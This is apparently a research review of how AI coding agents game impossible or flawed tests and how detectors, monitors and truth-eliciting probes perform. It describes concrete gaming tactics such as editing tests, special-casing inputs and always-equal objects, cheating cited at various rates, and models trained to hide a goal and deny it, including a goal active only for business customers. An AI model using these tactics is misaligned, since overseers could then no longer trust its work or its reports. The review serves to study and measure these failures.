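It is often hard to tell from a faulty program whether its author was gaming the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by making honest success impossible. They took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-competition problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. In a "one-off" problem, a single expected answer is wrong, so a test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. In a "conflicting" problem, the tests require two different answers for the same input.

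The agents were told to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have disobeyed. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench problems, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, which are simpler and involve a single file. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, or returned an object that evaluates as equal to whatever a test compares it with. On the conflicting problems, a program could pass by counting the tests' calls and changing its answer on the second call.

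The altered tests play the same role as the predictable mistakes in Friedl and colleagues' theorem about fallible evaluators. Unlike the agents in the theorem, real agents also responded to instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 gamed the tests up to 92 percent of the time under looser instructions, but 1 percent of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. Under the same strict instructions, o3, another OpenAI model, gamed the tests 33 percent of the time.

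Instructions helped less on the more complicated SWE-bench problems, where stricter wording lowered GPT-5's gaming rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Giving it a way to stop and ask for human help lowered the rate further, to 9 percent. The same option reduced o3's rate from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. At least for the OpenAI models, much of the gaming may have happened because the agents had no accepted way to report a problem.

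Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming almost to zero. This does not show that the agents became honest, because an agent that cannot see a faulty test cannot tell which wrong answer would pass it. Hiding tests removes the opportunity to game them, which is also why Barstad's trials keep some inputs back. However, agents solved fewer of the original, unaltered problems when the tests were hidden. Making the tests read-only avoided this drop, but agents could still write special cases.

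People can also look for gaming afterwards. AI monitors that read the agents' transcripts caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting gaming on LiveCodeBench problems. An AI judge worked very well in clear cases, and held-back tests added very little. One likely reason is that an honest program with a bug fails the held-back tests just as a program with copied answers does, so a failure shows that the program is wrong but not why.

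### How models learn to game tests, and how often they do it now

Training can teach a model to game tests if gaming them earns a reward. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for solving programming problems, but left it able to overwrite the function that ran the tests. In every run they observed, it learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it did so 79 percent of the time in evaluation. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training runs in which models learned to game the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for loopholes. The difference may depend on how easily a model finds the loophole by chance, because training can reward only what the model has tried.

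*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained to exploit loopholes in tasks where this does little harm also exploited them more often in tasks where doing so is more serious. So bad behaviour, like good behaviour, can carry over from checked cases to unchecked ones.

The most recent figures vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026, from 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

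According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 100 independent opportunities and cheated on each with a probability of 0.8 percent, it would have about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). At 4.1 percent, that chance would be more than 98 percent.

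The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time and the next best model 39 percent. In both tests, models differed widely, but neither test's rates can be assumed to hold for a new kind of task.

Much of this gaming is deliberate, at least in the sense that the models reason about it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In 72 percent of the cases that Thaman counted as gaming, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Models often presented the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

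UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also looked for prohibited actions in its tests of cybersecurity skills, without prompting any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models tested did so, and that when asked afterwards they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. A failure to understand the rule does not explain cheating of this kind.

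One reason for optimism is that the best current agents rarely exploit known loopholes, whereas GPT-5 did so on most of the one-off SWE-bench problems in 2025. The tests differ, so these figures give only a rough measure of the improvement, but the gaps between current models suggest that developers can influence this behaviour a lot. Writing special cases for tests also takes extra code, which Barstad's penalties are meant to discourage.

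A sceptic can reply that these rates count only the cheating that evaluators recognised. Training against detected cheating, like training against a lie detector, might only teach a model to cheat where nobody can tell. Tests with kinds of loophole that developers have never seen would help to reveal this, but only if somebody can recognise the cheating.

### Training on easy questions, or with no answers at all

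Programmers can at least run tests. For many other questions, people cannot reliably mark a model's answers, so researchers have looked for other ways to get true ones. One is easy-to-hard generalisation, in which they train a model on questions people can check, hoping it will also answer harder ones well.

A 2023 experiment made this hope look more realistic. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. The weak model stood in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. With a training method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, and far better than the weak model. However, a future model might imitate people's mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's, because it will have learned from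 a vast amount of human writing.

Other methods, known as unsupervised elicitation, use no labels. One of them, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It trains a probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe sees this activity twice, once after the answer "yes" to a question and once after "no", and gives each answer a probability of being right. If these are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training looks for a probe with a low value of

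(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't refer to truth. The method finds some property that divides the answers neatly in two, and people hope that this property is truth. Suppose each question mentions which answer a professor prefers. A probe that gives 0.9 to the professor's answer and 0.1 to the other also gets a penalty of 0.01, even when the professor is wrong.

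### Three ways in which earlier tests were too kind

Canavan and colleagues argue that such methods have looked better than they are because researchers tested them on convenient datasets. In those datasets, no other property stood out to the model more than truth, the training examples were split about evenly between true and false statements, and every question had a clear answer that the model could give. Questions beyond human ability may lack all three advantages, so Canavan and colleagues built datasets that removed them one at a time.

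The researchers tested the methods on two versions of the language model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some methods asked the model directly, or showed it examples it had labelled itself. Others trained probes, either without labels or on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Training only on number comparisons was a strong test of easy-to-hard generalisation, because the probe then had to judge mathematical solutions and computer commands. The researchers also trained some probes on the right answers, to see what was achievable.

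The experiment on properties that stand out more than truth used pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. One solution in each pair, chosen at random, was marked in some way. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had reached the same answer as the marked solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the marked solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was in a different tense. The professor's opinion was probably the mark most noticeable to the model.

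Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still sorted statements by political leaning.

These results matter for the evaluation simulator because what people believe might also stand out more than truth. A method that adopts a professor's opinion on a school problem could also adopt the general opinion on a question that everyone gets wrong. The researchers could see the mistake in the experiment because they knew the answers.

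Canavan and colleagues studied unbalanced training sets using sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. In real use, nearly all the available examples would be safe, so they trained the methods on sets that were 50, 99 or 100 percent safe. They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50 percent. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 75 percent.

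The probe trained on comparisons of numbers did not use these examples, so their balance did not affect it. It scored 87 percent with the larger model but 67 percent with the smaller one. Unbalanced sets did not always do harm. Two kinds of unlabelled probe surprised the researchers by doing at least as well as with a balanced set when every mathematical solution in the training set was wrong, though both did much worse when every solution was right.

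The last dataset mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the mathematical solutions' scores. The share is 50 percent if a method's scores have the same average and spread for both kinds of statement, and it can reach 100 percent if the method gives every opinion the same middling score. Every method stayed below 60 percent, although some ranked the mathematical solutions well. People therefore could not use a method's confidence to tell which of its answers to rely on.

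Canavan and colleagues had hoped that combining methods would help, but no combination worked reliably across the datasets. One trained a probe on both labelled easy questions and unlabelled hard ones. The easy questions were meant to exclude properties such as political leaning, and the hard ones to show which properties mattered for the task. Others took a weighted vote among 128 or 256 probes, in case some of them tracked truth. A vote of this kind was the only approach that tracked factual correctness more than politics on the fact-checked statements.

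Only the political opinions were uncheckable, so for those the researchers could measure confidence but not accuracy. For all the other questions, they had the answers and withheld them. The datasets therefore share some features with questions beyond human ability, but not their difficulty. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers recognised malicious commands quite well, and did better with the larger model, which might be grounds for optimism. The study did not test methods that retrain the whole model, such as weak-to-strong training, and its models are small and old by late-2026 standards.

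A sceptic would stress that no method worked everywhere, and that people discovered this only because they had the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that if a method fails on questions without known answers, people may not notice until something goes badly wrong. I think the sceptic's point matters more for uncheckable questions, because people would have to choose a method without knowing which of these difficulties they faced.

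### Detectors that respond to the wrong cue

Instead of extracting the truth, people could use the lie detectors mentioned earlier, which are usually probes trained on examples of honest and dishonest answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such probes respond to lying itself.

Researchers had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. The models also answered the same questions in their ordinary role as assistants, which gave 8,916 responses in total. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant.

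Most of the eight earlier detectors they tested did well at first, with an AUROC between 86 and 94 percent. But every lie came after instructions to play a character and every honest answer after instructions to be a helpful assistant, so a detector could have succeeded by recognising the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the instructions to play the character. Another test separated truth from obedience by asking for a sum such as 7 + 6 and telling the model to answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", followed it.

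The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. It includes three of the earlier detectors and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

| How researchers trained the detector | Different instructions | Same instructions | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| On facts that followed a request for honesty or dishonesty | 86% | 44% | 17% |
| On answers to a follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 90% | 33% | 14% |
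| On honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 91% | 90% | 3% |
| On simple facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly | 98% | 98% | 100% |

A score of 3 percent is much worse than guessing, and means the detector almost always rated the wrong but obedient answer as more honest. Models usually tell the truth when they follow instructions, so a detector trained on ordinary examples can learn to recognise obedience instead of honesty. This is the same kind of mistake as running to the right instead of looking for the coin.

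The new detector did better because its training included questions where the instructions called for a wrong answer, so following instructions was no longer a sign of a true answer. That makes its perfect score on the obedience test not very surprising. Its success with the characters is more impressive because its training did not include them. Still, removing the known cues may leave others. On a different model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" detector passed all three of the researchers' tests for misleading cues almost perfectly. But it scored only 17 percent when both answers followed a character's instructions, so some cue that nobody had identified must have misled it.

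The researchers already knew the facts these lies were about, so they could find such cues by deliberately separating them from truth. For questions nobody can answer, they could not be sure they had separated the right cues.

### Lies that the text does not reveal

More varied training data may make detectors more reliable. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a false statement that the model should have been able to identify as false. In nearly all of these cases, a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation showed that the statement was false. They trained probes for several large models on these transcripts, then tested them in very different situations.

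In one set of tests, an agent worked on an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, along with the answers "yes" and "no", and compared the probe's readings for the two answers. The best probes achieved an AUROC of 98.7 percent and cost far less to run than the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions, which achieved 97.7 percent. For the largest Qwen model, the detectors were set to flag 1 percent of innocent steps. At that setting, the best probe caught more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

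False alarms could still be a problem in practice, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose agents take a million steps a day, and 100 of them are sabotage. A detector that catches 90 of the sabotaged steps and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would raise about 10,090 alarms, of which fewer than 1 in 100 would be real.

The most relevant tests, by Hollinsworth and colleagues, involved lies that nobody could recognise from the text. Eight models had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and the same denial could be a lie from one model and honest from another. The probes separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 90 percent or more for five of the models, and of 81 and 83 percent for two others. The AUROC was only 63 percent for the last model, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The researchers found signs that this model may not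 have believed it had the goal when they asked.

Earlier work had found probes ineffective on most of these models, so the larger and more varied training set seems to have made a real difference. But a simpler method worked about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how likely it was to reply "no" rather than "yes". This method had a median AUROC of 91.3 percent across the eight models, compared with 90.8 percent for the probe.

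Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, where they often repeat the government's position. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98 percent on all but the smallest model. Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to an evaluation simulator, because training seems to have taught the models to give approved answers even where they had learned something else. The result suggests that a model can keep a usable record of the truth while giving the answer its evaluators prefer.

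In these tests the text did not reveal the lie, but the researchers had another way to label the answers. Either they had trained the hidden goal into the model, or an AI judge without the same censorship had marked the answers. They could not have labelled answers to a question that nobody can answer. Even a perfect lie detector would pass a false answer that the model believed, such as a wrong prediction about a strawberry plan.

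One of the eight models shows how a detector could miss a problem that appears only in untested cases. The model's instructions identified each user as a business customer or a free user. It had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when they asked about renting computer chips, and to deny having this goal. With free users it behaved normally. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies when the model denied the goal to business customers, but flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to free users, no more than its rate of false alarms. The denials to free users may have been honest, because the goal was inactive. But people who had tested the model only as free users would have found nothing wrong with its answers or its internal activity, and would have had no warning of what it would tell business customers.
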